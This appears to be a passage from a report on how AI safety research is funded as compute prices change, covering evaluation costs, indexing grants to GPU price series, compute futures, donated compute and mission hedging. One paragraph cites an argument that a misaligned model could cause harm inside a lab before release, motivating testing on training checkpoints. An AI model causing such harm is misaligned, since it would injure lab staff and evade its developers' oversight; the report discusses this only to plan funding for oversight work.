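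Zhu also cites an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers, Emberson and Roodman, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. He can't test that claim with his data, which cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it. The estimate also tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed level, so it's closer to Gundlach and colleagues' falling cost than to their rising one. According to Epoch AI's essay, the burden of high inference costs may not last because of such falls. That helps a team that can wait, but testing a new model is most useful around its release.

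### What evaluations have cost

Most of the published costs are for capability benchmarks, so they show what evaluation costs in general. AISI's cyber tests are a direct example of safety work. METR's RE-Bench measures how well agents do AI research, an ability that safety researchers also track. The figures for RE-Bench, GAIA, PaperBench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

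| Evaluation | What the bill covers | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tests | One attempt at one task | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| RE-Bench | One pass through 7 AI research tasks | $140–$840 |
| GAIA | One agent on a general assistant test | $8–$2,829 |
| RobotWorld | One model on 84 robot tasks | $34–$9,913 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
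| FrontierMath Erdős | One model on 68 open mathematics problems | About $20,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 |

The AISI cost per attempt is small, but it adds up over many tasks and repeated attempts. At the average price, testing one model once on each of 78 tasks would cost about $780, and ten attempts at each would cost about $7,800. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times to get statistically credible results would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

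The tests differ too much for these bills alone to show a trend. In 2022, a large evaluation called HELM cost roughly $100,000 for 30 models, or about $3,300 each. The Leaderboard cost $40,000 for nine models, or about $4,400 each.

FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how expensive failed attempts can make a test. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem in the official run, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Of the first five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. The compute for all attempts cost over $220,000.

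The 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $5,500 in total, so over 97% of the money went to attempts that failed. The same could easily happen in a safety evaluation. One cheap success can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a team may have to pay for hundreds of full-length failures before it can say with any confidence that the model probably can't.

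The formula also leaves out the cost of building the test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that accurate benchmarks of models' security skills were becoming cost-prohibitive as larger tests used more compute. The article gives no compute costs, and the only cost it itemises is for test material. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark would require his team to buy details of zero-days, which are software flaws that haven't been made public. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model attempted it.

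Testers told Axios that time and access limited their work, as well as money. Some had days to study a model before its release instead of the weeks they used to have, and several teams often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so a larger budget would not have let them do more runs.

### Which studies need frontier training

Frontier developers' compute costs are growing much faster than rental prices. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so the cost of training one model may have grown faster or more slowly. In April 2026, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* put the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. That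 range now looks outdated, since Anthropic spends about $100 million a day on compute.

Most safety studies don't include training on that scale. A team that evaluates a finished model or does interpretability work on an open-weight one pays only to run it, because the lab has already paid for the training. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training.

A study of how behaviour develops during training needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved along the way, but not necessarily a training budget. The research group EleutherAI trained 16 fairly small models, called Pythia, and released 154 checkpoints of each for others to study. Testing all 2,464 checkpoints may still cost more than training the models did.

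Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm inside the lab before its release. If he is right, outside testers should start during training. They would need access to the lab's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and would have to pay for the full evaluation on each one. An evaluation that costs $10,000 on a finished model would cost $200,000 on 20 checkpoints.

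The studies that do need frontier training examine what would have happened if a lab had trained its model differently. For example, to find out whether removing dangerous biology texts from the training data makes a model safer, a team has to train two models that differ only in those texts. It can do this cheaply with small models, but it can't be sure that the result holds for the largest ones. Repeating the comparison at the frontier would require a second full training run, which only a lab could afford. A lab could instead remove the texts from the training data of a model it was going to train anyway. That would add little to the cost, but there would be no otherwise identical model to compare it with.

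## How can a budget be indexed to compute prices?

A funder indexes a budget by promising in advance to adjust it in line with a published price index. If the index rises by 10%, so does the budget. This protects a team when GPU-hours or tokens become more expensive, but it doesn't help when studies need more of them.

No AI safety funder or lab seems to have published a budget indexed to compute prices, though private agreements may contain indexing clauses. The closest precedent comes from US medical research.

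### Writing the rule

The rule needs a base date, which should be the date when the team costed its plan. Choosing a different date can turn a price rise into a fall. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. The March 2026 price of $2.35 is 23% below the middle of that range, but 38% above the price in October 2025, the example team's base date.

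The weights are the shares of the budget that went to staff and compute at the base date, which were 70% and 30% for the $10 million team. Grantees' needs differ a lot, so using one set of weights for all of them would save a funder work but fit some teams poorly. If staff costs rise by 4% and compute by 38%, a team that spends a tenth of its budget on compute needs 7% more money, and one that spends 60% on compute needs nearly 25% more.

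Each weight also needs a price series. National pay statistics might work for staff. For compute, the rule should name the publisher, the chip, the contract length and the month in which the price is read, because vague descriptions can lead to disputes. In August 2026 Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that A100 and H100 rental prices had risen about 20% since January, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Figures from the same company on a Taiwanese news site imply a rise of about 50% for the H100. For the example team, the difference between those two figures amounts to $900,000.

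The last choices are how often to review the award and how much it may change. A yearly review suits a team on one-year contracts, while a team that rents on demand might need one every quarter. A cap limits what the funder pays, and a floor limits how far the award can fall. Suppose the price of a GPU-hour dropped from $2.35 to $1.70 while staff costs rose by 4%. The index would cut a $10 million award to $9.45 million, and the team could still buy everything it bought before. A floor at $10 million would let the team keep the other $550,000.

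### Fixed, current and chained weights

Economists have two standard ways to weight a price index:

$$\text{Laspeyres} = \frac{\sum p_t\, q_0}{\sum p_0\, q_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Paasche} = \frac{\sum p_t\, q_t}{\sum p_0\, q_t}$$

Here $p$ is the price of each item and $q$ the quantity, at the base date (0) or today ($t$). A Laspeyres index measures the change in the cost of what the team bought at the base date. The basket index of 1.143 in the $10 million example is a Laspeyres index. A Paasche index measures the change in the cost of what the team buys now.

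The Paasche index undercompensates a team that has already cut its compute, because it gives compute less weight once the team can no longer afford as much of it. With a fixed $10 million, the example team kept every post and reduced its GPU-hours from 1.76 million to 1.16 million. Those purchases would have cost $8.97 million at base-date prices, so the Paasche index is 10 divided by 8.97, or 1.115. An award of $11.15 million would still leave the team about 7% short of its original GPU-hours.

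Laspeyres weights go out of date. After a few years the team may have moved most of its work from rented chips to paid model access, but its award would still follow the price of chips. A chained index deals with this by updating the weights at each review and multiplying the yearly changes together.

Chaining can give the wrong result when prices swing, a problem statisticians call chain drift. Suppose the price of a GPU-hour returns to $1.70 in the second year and salaries stay flat. A Laspeyres index measured from the base date would be 1.028, because only salaries have risen since then. If the team had cut its GPU-hours in the first year, leaving compute at 27% of its spending, the chained index would be 1.143 × 0.925, or 1.057. The team would get about $290,000 too much, even though a GPU-hour costs the same as it did at the start. Because GPU prices move so much, a funder would probably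 do better to fix the weights for the length of a grant and reset them at renewal.

### When the chip changes

An index has to compare like with like, which gets difficult when a team moves to a new generation of chips. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.35 and its successor for $4.70, but the successor gets through three times as much of the team's work in an hour. The price per hour has doubled, while the price of the work has fallen by a third:

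$$\text{adjusted price ratio} = \frac{\text{new price} \div \text{old price}}{\text{new output} \div \text{old output}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Without the adjustment, the index would double the team's compute money and pay for three times as much work as before.

The hard part is measuring output, because a chip that triples the speed of inference may speed up an interpretability experiment much less. Even clusters of identical chips can perform differently because of their networking and configuration, according to The Next Web. The most reliable measure is probably how long one of the team's own standard experiments takes on each chip, and the team can share those timings with its funder.

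A funder can avoid measuring output by linking the two price series in a month when both chips are on the market. The index follows the old chip's price until then and the new chip's percentage changes afterwards, so the switch causes no jump. This assumes that the gap in rents reflects the gap in usefulness, but the gap in rents can be unstable. In spring 2026, the B200's premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, according to Tunguz (2026). Linking over several months of prices would reduce the risk of relying on an unusual month.

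Quality adjustment can leave teams that pay by the token underfunded. Zhu's token price indices treat a more capable model at the same price as a price cut, which makes sense for a team that uses models as tools. But if a team has to evaluate each new frontier model, an award tied to such an index would fall while the team's bill stayed the same or rose. That team needs an index of the list prices of the models it has to test.

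### The precedent in medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has its own price index, the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index. It tracks the prices of what NIH pays for, such as researchers' salaries, supplies and equipment. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Economic Analysis updates the index every year under an agreement with NIH. According to NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index*, the annual change in the index shows how much NIH's budget must change to keep its purchasing power.

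The White House budget office's annual guidance typically refers to a broader measure, the GDP price index. The biomedical index has tended to rise faster over the long run, so a budget that only kept up with general inflation would have bought less research over time.

Congress consults the biomedical index when setting NIH's budget but isn't required to match it. Sekar and Angert (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, found that NIH's purchasing power peaked in 2003 and then declined fairly steadily for more than a decade. Congress raised the budget by 3% to 9% a year from 2016 to 2023, faster than the index rose, but funding has been roughly flat since. They estimate that the 2026 budget is worth 10.3% less than the 2003 budget in real terms, so NIH would need about 11.5% more money to return to its peak.

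The index has at least given people a shared figure to use in budget debates. The Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research's *The Ad Hoc Group Fiscal Year 2027 Recommendation* (2026) takes it into account when it proposes a budget for NIH. The coalition also says that leading medical research experts have over the years recommended that funding grow 4% to 6% above inflation, which would increase NIH's purchasing power rather than just maintain it. A private AI safety funder could go further than Congress and write the index into its grant agreements.

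A compute price index could also divide the work the way the biomedical index does. An outside agency calculates the biomedical index's past values, so NIH can't inflate them to get more money. NIH staff project its future values. Those projections are needed because funders usually set budgets before they know what prices will be.

GPU indices have no official projections, but futures prices might eventually take their place. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes planned contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices for each of the next 36 months. The prices of these contracts would show what traders expect to pay. Campbell's article *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reports that the exchange had hoped to start in early October but could not get regulatory approval in time.

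### What the GPU indices measure

One of SemiAnalysis's two H100 series is an index of one-year contract prices. Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers and checks their answers against real transactions, a few of which it arranges itself. It then reports the range that covers the middle half of prices. For March 2026 that range was $2.00 to $2.70, and the often-quoted $2.35 is its midpoint. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out that month.

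The other series is an hourly composite, which SemiAnalysis also calculates for the A100 and B200. It combines prices from large cloud companies, neoclouds and marketplaces, gives the large cloud companies more weight, and rejects any price that jumps implausibly. The H100 version also draws on the contract surveys. SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the weights or the size of jump it rejects, so a funder and a grantee couldn't recalculate the composite if they disagreed about it.

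Ornn's compute price index is based on completed transactions, with a separate series for each chip. ICE (2026), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans to launch futures on the index and describes it as the first compute index based only on completed transactions. The Innermost Loop's *The First Major-Exchange Compute Futures* adds that the index excludes posted prices and surveys, but the newsletter's author helped found Ornn and has a financial interest in it.

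Transaction prices are good evidence because it's possible that nobody pays the posted price. But Ornn's transaction data tracks the spot market, and SemiAnalysis says most rentals happen under private contracts of six months or longer. A nonprofit on a one-year contract would therefore find few similar deals in Ornn's data.

Silicon Data draws on the broadest data. Its H100 index processes 3.5 million data points a day from more than 30 sources to produce an average rental price, according to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*. The company also adjusts for differences between H100 configurations (Silicon Data, 2025). CME Group (2026) describes the company's indices as benchmarks for on-demand rates, so they too leave out long contracts.

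Silicon Data also may not be fully independent. Its investors include CME Group, whose futures would settle against Silicon Data's indices, and trading firms such as DRW and Jump, which may well trade those futures. The Next Web notes that such ties are common in commodity markets. A funder could still protect itself by naming a second index to use if the first is discontinued or its method changes.

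A funder that wants a formula it can check line by line could borrow from CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that sets out every step but that the company's oversight body has not approved. The index averages on-demand H100 quotes from 15 named providers and marketplaces, caps each one's weight at 25%, and leaves out the largest cloud companies. It also drops a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% between readings. This removes errors but could also hide a real price rise. A provider that went from the median price to 40% above it in one step would drop out until the gap shrank to 30%.

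### Three rules for the $10 million team

The table shows what the example team could buy at March 2026 prices under three rules if it keeps every post.

| Rule | Award | Left for compute | GPU-hours | Change in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indexing | $10.00M | $2.72M | 1.16M | −34% |
| 3% general inflation | $10.30M | $3.02M | 1.29M | −27% |
| Basket index | $11.43M | $4.15M | 1.76M | None |

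Indexing the award to general inflation adds $300,000, but higher staff costs take up $280,000 of that. This leaves $20,000 towards a $1.15 million rise in the cost of compute. The basket index covers both increases in full, but the funder has to provide an extra $1.43 million.

### An index that doesn't match the bill

The basket index restores the team's GPU-hours only because it uses the same one-year contract price that the team pays. If it used another price series, the award could be far from the amount needed to buy those hours. Economists call this basis risk.

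SemiAnalysis's two H100 series show how large the error can be. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose by 38%, while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. If the funder had indexed the budget to the composite, the team would have received $10.24 million and lost 29% of its GPU-hours. That is slightly more than it would have lost with general inflation indexing, even though the composite is an H100 index from a serious publisher.

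The best protection is to choose an index that matches the team's contract in chip type and length. The agreement could also have the two sides check the index against the team's invoices each year. If the percentage change in the price the team pays differed from the change in the index by more than, say, 10 percentage points, they would choose a better series for the following year.

### Awards that swing with the market

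An award tied to GPU prices can change too fast to plan around. Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose 114% in six weeks in spring 2026. At the end of those six weeks, a team with the example's weights that rented B200s would have been due $13.4 million instead of $10 million, with no change in salaries.

Averaging smooths such jumps. According to The Innermost Loop, Ornn's futures settle on an average over the whole contract period, weighted by trading volume. But an average lags when prices keep rising. The midpoints of SemiAnalysis's one-year range for January to March 2026 average about $2.07. If the funder used that figure, the example team would get $10.93 million, but it would have to sign at $2.35 and would lose 12% of its GPU-hours. Averaging therefore suits a team that rents throughout the year better than one that signs a single contract.

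A separate compute line keeps swings in compute prices from affecting salaries. The funder raises the $7 million for staff in the usual way and indexes only the $3 million for compute. It can also limit how far the compute line may move in a year, which is called a corridor. With a ceiling of 25%, the line would rise to $3.75 million and buy about 10% fewer GPU-hours than at the base date. The funder would know in advance that the increase could be at most $750,000. Any rise above the ceiling could carry over to the next review.

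### The motive to economise

A team may be less careful with its compute if someone else covers every price rise. The problem is serious when a funder reimburses actual bills, because the team gains nothing by finding a cheaper provider.

An index avoids most of the problem because it follows the market price, whatever the team pays. If the example team received its indexed $4.15 million for compute and got chips at $2.15 per GPU-hour instead of $2.35, it would have 9% more GPU-hours than at the base date. It would still have a reason to use less compute, because each GPU-hour it gave up would free more money for staff than before. That incentive exists only if the funder lets the team move money out of the compute line.

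Weights that follow recent spending would bring the problem back, because a team could raise its future awards by spending more on whichever item was rising fastest in price. This is another reason to fix the weights for the length of the grant.

### Funders with fixed incomes

Indexing moves the risk of higher prices from the team to the funder, which may have no more money when prices rise. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and supports ten teams like the one in the example. After the price changes, fully indexing all ten grants would cost $114.3 million. The funder could afford eight teams at the indexed amount, with $8.6 million left over, or all ten with grants worth an eighth less in real terms. If it has promised indexing to its existing grantees, new applicants will probably bear most of the loss.

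The funder could promise in the agreement to pay the indexed amount only as far as its reserve allows, and to scale back every team's increase by the same proportion if the reserve runs short. To cover the full 14.3% rise out of a $100 million budget, the funder would have to hold back $12.5 million at the start. Each team would begin with $8.75 million instead of $10 million, and the funder could spend any unused reserve on new grants at the end of the year.

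## How can funders protect grants without indexing them?

A funder that can't promise to follow an index has other ways to limit the effect of rising prices. It can reserve chips at today's price or give compute instead of money. It can also hold futures or shares that should gain value when compute gets more expensive, or hold back part of a grant until the team knows its costs. Most of these can leave a team worse off than a plain cash grant if prices move the wrong way.

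### Reserving GPU time

A team or its funder can reserve a number of chips at an agreed price for a fixed term. The example team's one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour kept its bill steady while rents rose, but the protection ends with the contract. Renewing at $2.35 costs $4.15 million instead of $3 million. A two-year contract at $1.70 would have put off the extra $1.15 million for another year.

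A long contract signed before prices fall leaves a grant buying less compute than it could. One-year H100 contracts cost about $3.05 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023. A team that locked in that price for three years, with $3 million a year to spend, would have received 984,000 GPU-hours a year. A new customer in October 2025 could get 1.76 million for the same money. At October 2025 prices, the team would have been overpaying by $1.33 million a year. In March 2026, after months of rising rents, its price would still have been 30% above the market.

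Signing in early 2024 could have led to a worse result. A team that locked in about $4 an hour, half the peak price of about $8, would have got 43% of the GPU-hours that a new customer got for the same money in October 2025.

A team also pays for reserved hours that it doesn't use, and it can't save them for later. The price it really pays is

$$\text{price per hour used} = \frac{\text{contract price}}{\text{share of reserved hours used}}$$

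At $1.70, a team that uses 72% of its hours pays about $2.35 for each hour used, which wipes out the saving over the March price. Research teams often spend weeks designing an experiment or writing up results, when they need few chips. Selling the spare hours may be difficult. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, as saying that compute has no deep, transparent secondary market.

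Prepaying for compute hours goes further, and could suit a funder with a surplus this year and an uncertain income next year. But if the provider goes bankrupt before supplying the hours, the team may have to wait with the other creditors and could lose most of the money. This was a plausible risk in October 2026, when investors doubted whether data centre operators with heavy debts could earn adequate returns, according to Asianet Newsable. A team that pays monthly would also lose its low price in a bankruptcy, but it would keep the money it had not yet paid.

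Staggered contracts limit a team's losses whether rents rise or fall. If the example team had split its hours evenly between a one-year and a two-year contract, both at $1.70 an hour, renewal would have added $570,000 to its costs instead of $1.15 million. If rents had fallen, it would have been stuck with the old price on only half its hours.

A funder could also reserve one large block of chips for several grantees. When one team is writing up, another can use its chips, so fewer hours go unused. Ten teams like the one in the example would need about 2,000 chips, and a single order of that size might also get a better price than ten separate orders for 200.

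### Giving compute instead of money

A gift of compute moves the price risk from the team to the donor if the gift is set in hours. The Center for AI Safety, a single donor, runs a cluster of 256 A100s that would provide 2.24 million GPU-hours if it ran all year. That is more hours than the example team rents, but an A100 does less work in an hour than an H100, and many projects share the cluster.

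| Programme | What it gives | Effect of a rise in GPU rents |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Free time on 256 A100s | Users keep the same hours |
| Alignment Project | Usually £50,000–£1 million, plus access to compute | The cash buys fewer hours; the compute depends on its unit |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Access to resources for AI research in general | An award in hours holds its value; one in dollars shrinks |
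| Nvidia's UK pledge | Compute valued at $50 million a year | Fewer hours, if Nvidia counts them at market prices |
| Cloud companies' credits | Dollars to spend with one provider | Fewer hours once the provider raises its prices |

When Nebius raised its prices in October 2026, a dollar credit there bought 14% fewer H100-hours, while an award in hours would have lost nothing. But an award in hours doesn't grow when prices fall, as a credit's buying power does, and it ties the team to one model of chip, which newer chips gradually outperform.

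A credit can be worth less than its face value from the start, because the team can spend it with only one provider. In August 2026 Amazon's reserved H100 blocks cost $5.19 an hour, while the median list price across 69 providers was $3.38. A $100,000 credit that covered only those blocks would have bought 19,300 hours, which would have cost about $65,000 at the median price. A funder that counts donated credits towards a team's budget should therefore value them at what the same hours would cost elsewhere.

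Token prices have been falling, and a lab's model access credit set in dollars buys more tokens if the lab cuts the price of the model under test. The credit may still not go far on the newest models. One run of the RobotWorld test on GPT-6 Astra cost $9,913, so a $10,000 credit would pay for only one such run.

Donors' incentives can make free compute unreliable. A lab that gives away a million H100-hours gives up about $1.7 million in rent at October 2025 prices and $2.35 million at March 2026 prices. Donors therefore have the most reason to cut their programmes when rents are high, which is when teams most need them. Many access programmes don't state how long access lasts, so a team could lose it mid-study.

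A team that relies on one lab for free access can also lose some of its independence, because the lab usually decides which models the team can use, how heavily and for how long. If the team finds something embarrassing to the lab, it has to consider whether publishing will affect next year's access. This can influence what the team chooses to study even if the lab makes no threats.

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the nonprofit FAR.AI says that having a range of funders helps it stay independent while it works with frontier labs. It says its backers include the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is a grantee's own account in a funding announcement, so it's weak evidence that the arrangement works. But the reasoning is sound, because a team can more easily withstand losing one of five donors than losing its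 only donor.

An intermediary may also help. OpenAI has committed money to the Alignment Project, but the UK's AI Security Institute runs the fund, so a grantee doesn't have to ask OpenAI directly. A funder can also keep enough cash in reserve to buy access at the list price if a lab ends its free programme. Neither step helps when a model isn't sold publicly, since only the lab can provide access to it.

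### Compute futures

A future is a contract on the price of something at a later date. A team that expects to rent chips next year could buy futures now, and if rents rose, its gain on the futures would help to pay the higher bill. For a contract that settles in cash,

$$\text{gain} = (\text{index at settlement} - \text{agreed price}) \times \text{GPU-hours covered}$$

CME Group, the largest US futures exchange company, plans contracts that each cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month. The example team would need 2,400 contracts to cover its 200 chips for a year. CME Group's published non-member fees for electronic trading and cash settlement total $6.85 a contract, so the team would pay about $16,400, or less than a cent per GPU-hour, before any broker charges.

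If the team could have bought futures at $1.70 in October 2025, and the index had followed one-year contract prices up to $2.35, the team would have gained $1.14 million, almost exactly the increase in its rent. But futures protect a buyer only against prices higher than the market already expects, and traders who expected a rise would probably not have sold at $1.70. If the futures had cost $2.00, the team would have gained about $610,000.

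The index might also move differently from the team's chip rental price. If the futures had tracked SemiAnalysis' hourly composite, which fell slightly over those months, the team would have lost about $70,000 on them and still paid the extra $1.15 million for its chips.

A buyer also needs cash on hand in case prices fall, because exchanges collect losses as they arise, usually every day. If the index dropped from $2.35 to $1.70, the example team would owe $1.14 million. It would get most of that back through cheaper compute rental, but perhaps not until months later. A grant-funded nonprofit may not have the cash, and its grant agreements may not let it use research money this way.

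CME Group's contracts were not yet trading in early December 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, extended its review in September. On 4 November CME Group agreed to another 60 days, so trading will begin in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). In return, CME Group asked that no other regulated exchange be allowed to list similar contracts in the meantime.

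The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be standardised or widely traded enough to support a normal futures market. Most compute changes hands in private deals, and a few large suppliers may be able to influence prices, according to its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Prices also vary a lot between providers, regions and types of contract.

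An earlier failed market supports that caution. Traders tried to create a market in internet bandwidth in 1999 but struggled to agree on a standard product because reliability and quality varied so much, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. The attempt collapsed along with its main backer, the energy company Enron.

Smaller markets have started without CME Group. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that Terry Duffy, CME Group's chief executive, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. In July Kalshi also began publishing forward price curves for the B200, H200 and A100, which show the prices its traders expect at later dates. Kutler says these could serve as a reference for private contracts between a buyer and a seller.

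Compute Desk (2026) reports that futures on the H100, H200, B200 and B300 were trading in Europe by 3 December 2026, on a venue regulated in Cyprus. The company's own indices determine how much each contract pays. Those indices use private deals for bulk reserved capacity, so they should fit a team on a one-year contract better than an on-demand index would. But only professional participants admitted as members of the venue can trade, and the company's announcement gives no trading volumes, so it's unclear whether a buyer could find a seller at a fair price.

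Compute Desk's chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, told the CFTC that indices built from on-demand and short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because small trades can move prices in such a thin market. He sells a competing index, so he has an interest in saying this. But Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, raises a similar concern in 金融界's report that related companies could trade with each other to create a false impression of demand.

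A small safety team could not realistically use any of these contracts at the end of 2026. It would need membership or a broker, cash to cover losses and someone who understood the contracts. A large funder might trade them on behalf of many grantees once US trading begins, and pass on any gains as extra grants. Even then, the futures would pay out only cash, so a team without a reservation would still have to find chips when providers had sold out.

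Futures also offer little to evaluation teams that pay by the token, because the contracts from CME Group and the Cyprus venue all track chip rental prices. The CFTC notes that a contract could instead track the price of a stated volume of tokens.

### Mission hedging

A funder with an endowment can try to choose investments that rise in value when its costs rise. *Generalized 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) describes a broader version of this idea as investing in "bad" to do more good. For example, a climate charity might hold shares in oil companies. If the oil business does well and the climate gets worse, the charity has more money when its work is most needed. An AI safety funder would hold shares in companies that profit from rapid AI development.

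Suppose a funder has $100 million to invest for a year before it pays for ten teams like the one in the example. In an AI boom, GPU rents rise by 38% and the ten budgets cost $114.3 million. In a slump, rents fall by 20% and the budgets cost $96.8 million. Staff costs go up by 4% in both cases. An ordinary portfolio returns 5% either way, while AI shares gain 40% in a boom and lose 30% in a slump. (All the investment returns are invented.)

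| Investments | Money in a boom | Share of costs covered | Money in a slump | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portfolio only | $105.0M | 92% | $105.0M | 108% |
| $26.5M of it in AI shares | $114.3M | 100% | $95.7M | 99% |

The AI shares work almost perfectly here because they rise and fall with rents. But if rents rose 38% while the shares lost 30%, the funder would have $95.7 million to meet $114.3 million of costs. That would cover only 84% of them, less than if it had never bought the shares.

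Nvidia's shares can fall just when a team has to renew at a high price. They fell 7.6% in October 2026, up to the date of Asianet Newsable's report, even though GPU rents had risen sharply since January. A funder that sold $3 million of the shares at that point to pay for a renewal would have received about $246,000 less than the same shares were worth at the start of the month. This doesn't show how the shares did as a hedge over the whole year, because the fall covers part of one month and the rise in rents covers most of a year.

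Shares in companies that rent out GPUs can also fail as a hedge, even though these companies receive the rents directly. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the companies hit hardest in the same sell-off, because investors worried about debt and about whether AI infrastructure would pay for itself. Nebius had just raised its rental prices, so a funder that held its shares while its grantees rented its chips would have lost money on the shares as the grantees' costs rose.

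One of Hillebrandt's conditions, that the company must not hedge too much of its own risk, helps explain why this can happen. A neocloud that has rented out most of its chips for five years at fixed prices gains little when rental prices rise sharply, so its shares may not rise. Hillebrandt also requires that markets be efficient and that the company cause the harmful activity rather than merely move in line with it.

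How much a hedge helps depends on the correlation between its returns and the funder's costs, which is 1 if the two always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. If the funder buys the ideal amount, the hedge removes a fraction of the variance (a measure of uncertainty) in those costs equal to the correlation squared. The hedge removes 64% of the variance if the correlation is 0.8, but only 9% if it is 0.3.

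Concentrated investments also tend to grow more slowly over the long run, because large losses are hard to recover from. A portfolio that loses 30% has to gain 43% to get back to where it started. As an approximation,

$$\text{long-run growth} \approx \text{average yearly return} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of yearly returns. If two portfolios have the same average return but standard deviations of 15% and 30%, the second grows about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly. A funder would therefore want to hold a fairly small amount of AI shares even if it accepted the argument for them.

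The original argument also assumes that money does more good when the problem gets worse. Higher compute prices reduce that benefit because each dollar buys less research. If an AI boom made a study twice as valuable and 14% more expensive, a dollar would still do about 1.75 times as much good as before. If the boom made studies more expensive but no more valuable, the funder would have more money when each dollar bought the least research. It could still keep its promises to existing grantees, which may be reason enough to use this approach.

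Another objection is that owning shares in AI companies creates a conflict of interest. A commenter on a post by Todd on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety donors, urges those donors to sell such shares. The commenter compares them to climate donors who invest in oil and argues that the case for mission hedging doesn't excuse the investment. The objection seems strongest for a funder that pays people to evaluate a lab's models, since a bad result could reduce the value of the funder's shares in that lab. Holding shares in a chipmaker instead would weaken the conflict but not remove it.

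### Contingency lines and staged top-ups

A simpler approach is to add a contingency line. The funder approves the $10 million grant and sets aside up to, say, $1.5 million that the team can claim only if compute costs more than planned. The team might show this with quotes from three providers, and the funder would cover the difference between the lowest quote and the planned price. If the lowest quote were $2.35 per GPU-hour, the example team would claim $1.15 million. If prices stayed the same, the funder could spend the $1.5 million on something else.

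The payment depends on quotes for the chips the team needs, so it avoids the mismatch that can spoil an index or a hedge. It can also cover changes that no price index would capture. For example, if a new model needs twice as many tokens per test, the team can explain why and ask for more money. But somebody has to judge each request, and a team can't be sure of the answer when it plans its work.

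With staged top-ups, the funder pays the grant in instalments and sets the size of each one when it is due. Suppose the funder pays for compute every six months. In the first half-year, 882,000 GPU-hours cost $1.5 million at $1.70 an hour. In the second, the same number cost $2.07 million at $2.35 an hour, so the funder adds about $570,000. If rents had fallen, the second payment would have been smaller than the first.

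Short instalments can make compute harder to get, though. A team with only six months of funding can't safely sign a one-year contract, and short-term renters often have to take whatever capacity is left. The funder can avoid this by releasing the full contract price for the year's compute when the team signs.

### Should philanthropic money buy compute at all?

Safety funders seem to have published little about what they will do when compute prices rise. Their programmes show more, since the Alignment Project and the Center for AI Safety both provide compute directly. FAR.AI's announcement of more than $30 million in funding says the money will go to research staff, a technical governance division, fellowships and events, but gives no figure for compute.

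Some donors think philanthropy should pay for very little compute. AI companies already run many experiments, so a grant for another one may add little. Some of these donors also doubt that experiments on today's models can solve the central problem of alignment, because a later system might suddenly become much more capable and behave differently. On that view, donors should pay people to work on theory and leave large experiments to the companies.

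The usual reply, that compute costs little next to the people who use it, holds for smaller studies but not for the largest. If a project isn't worth $10,000 of compute, it probably isn't worth a researcher's salary either, and the estimate of $7,800 for ten rounds of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests supports this. But Epoch AI's attempts at 68 mathematics problems cost over $220,000, and the example team spends 30% of its budget on compute.

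The argument that companies already do the work is also weaker for evaluation than for general experiments. A lab can test its own models, but outsiders have less reason to trust the results than those of an independent test. If philanthropic funders won't pay for independent tests, the testers have to get their compute from governments or from the companies whose models they test.

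## What does a fixed share of a lab's compute protect?

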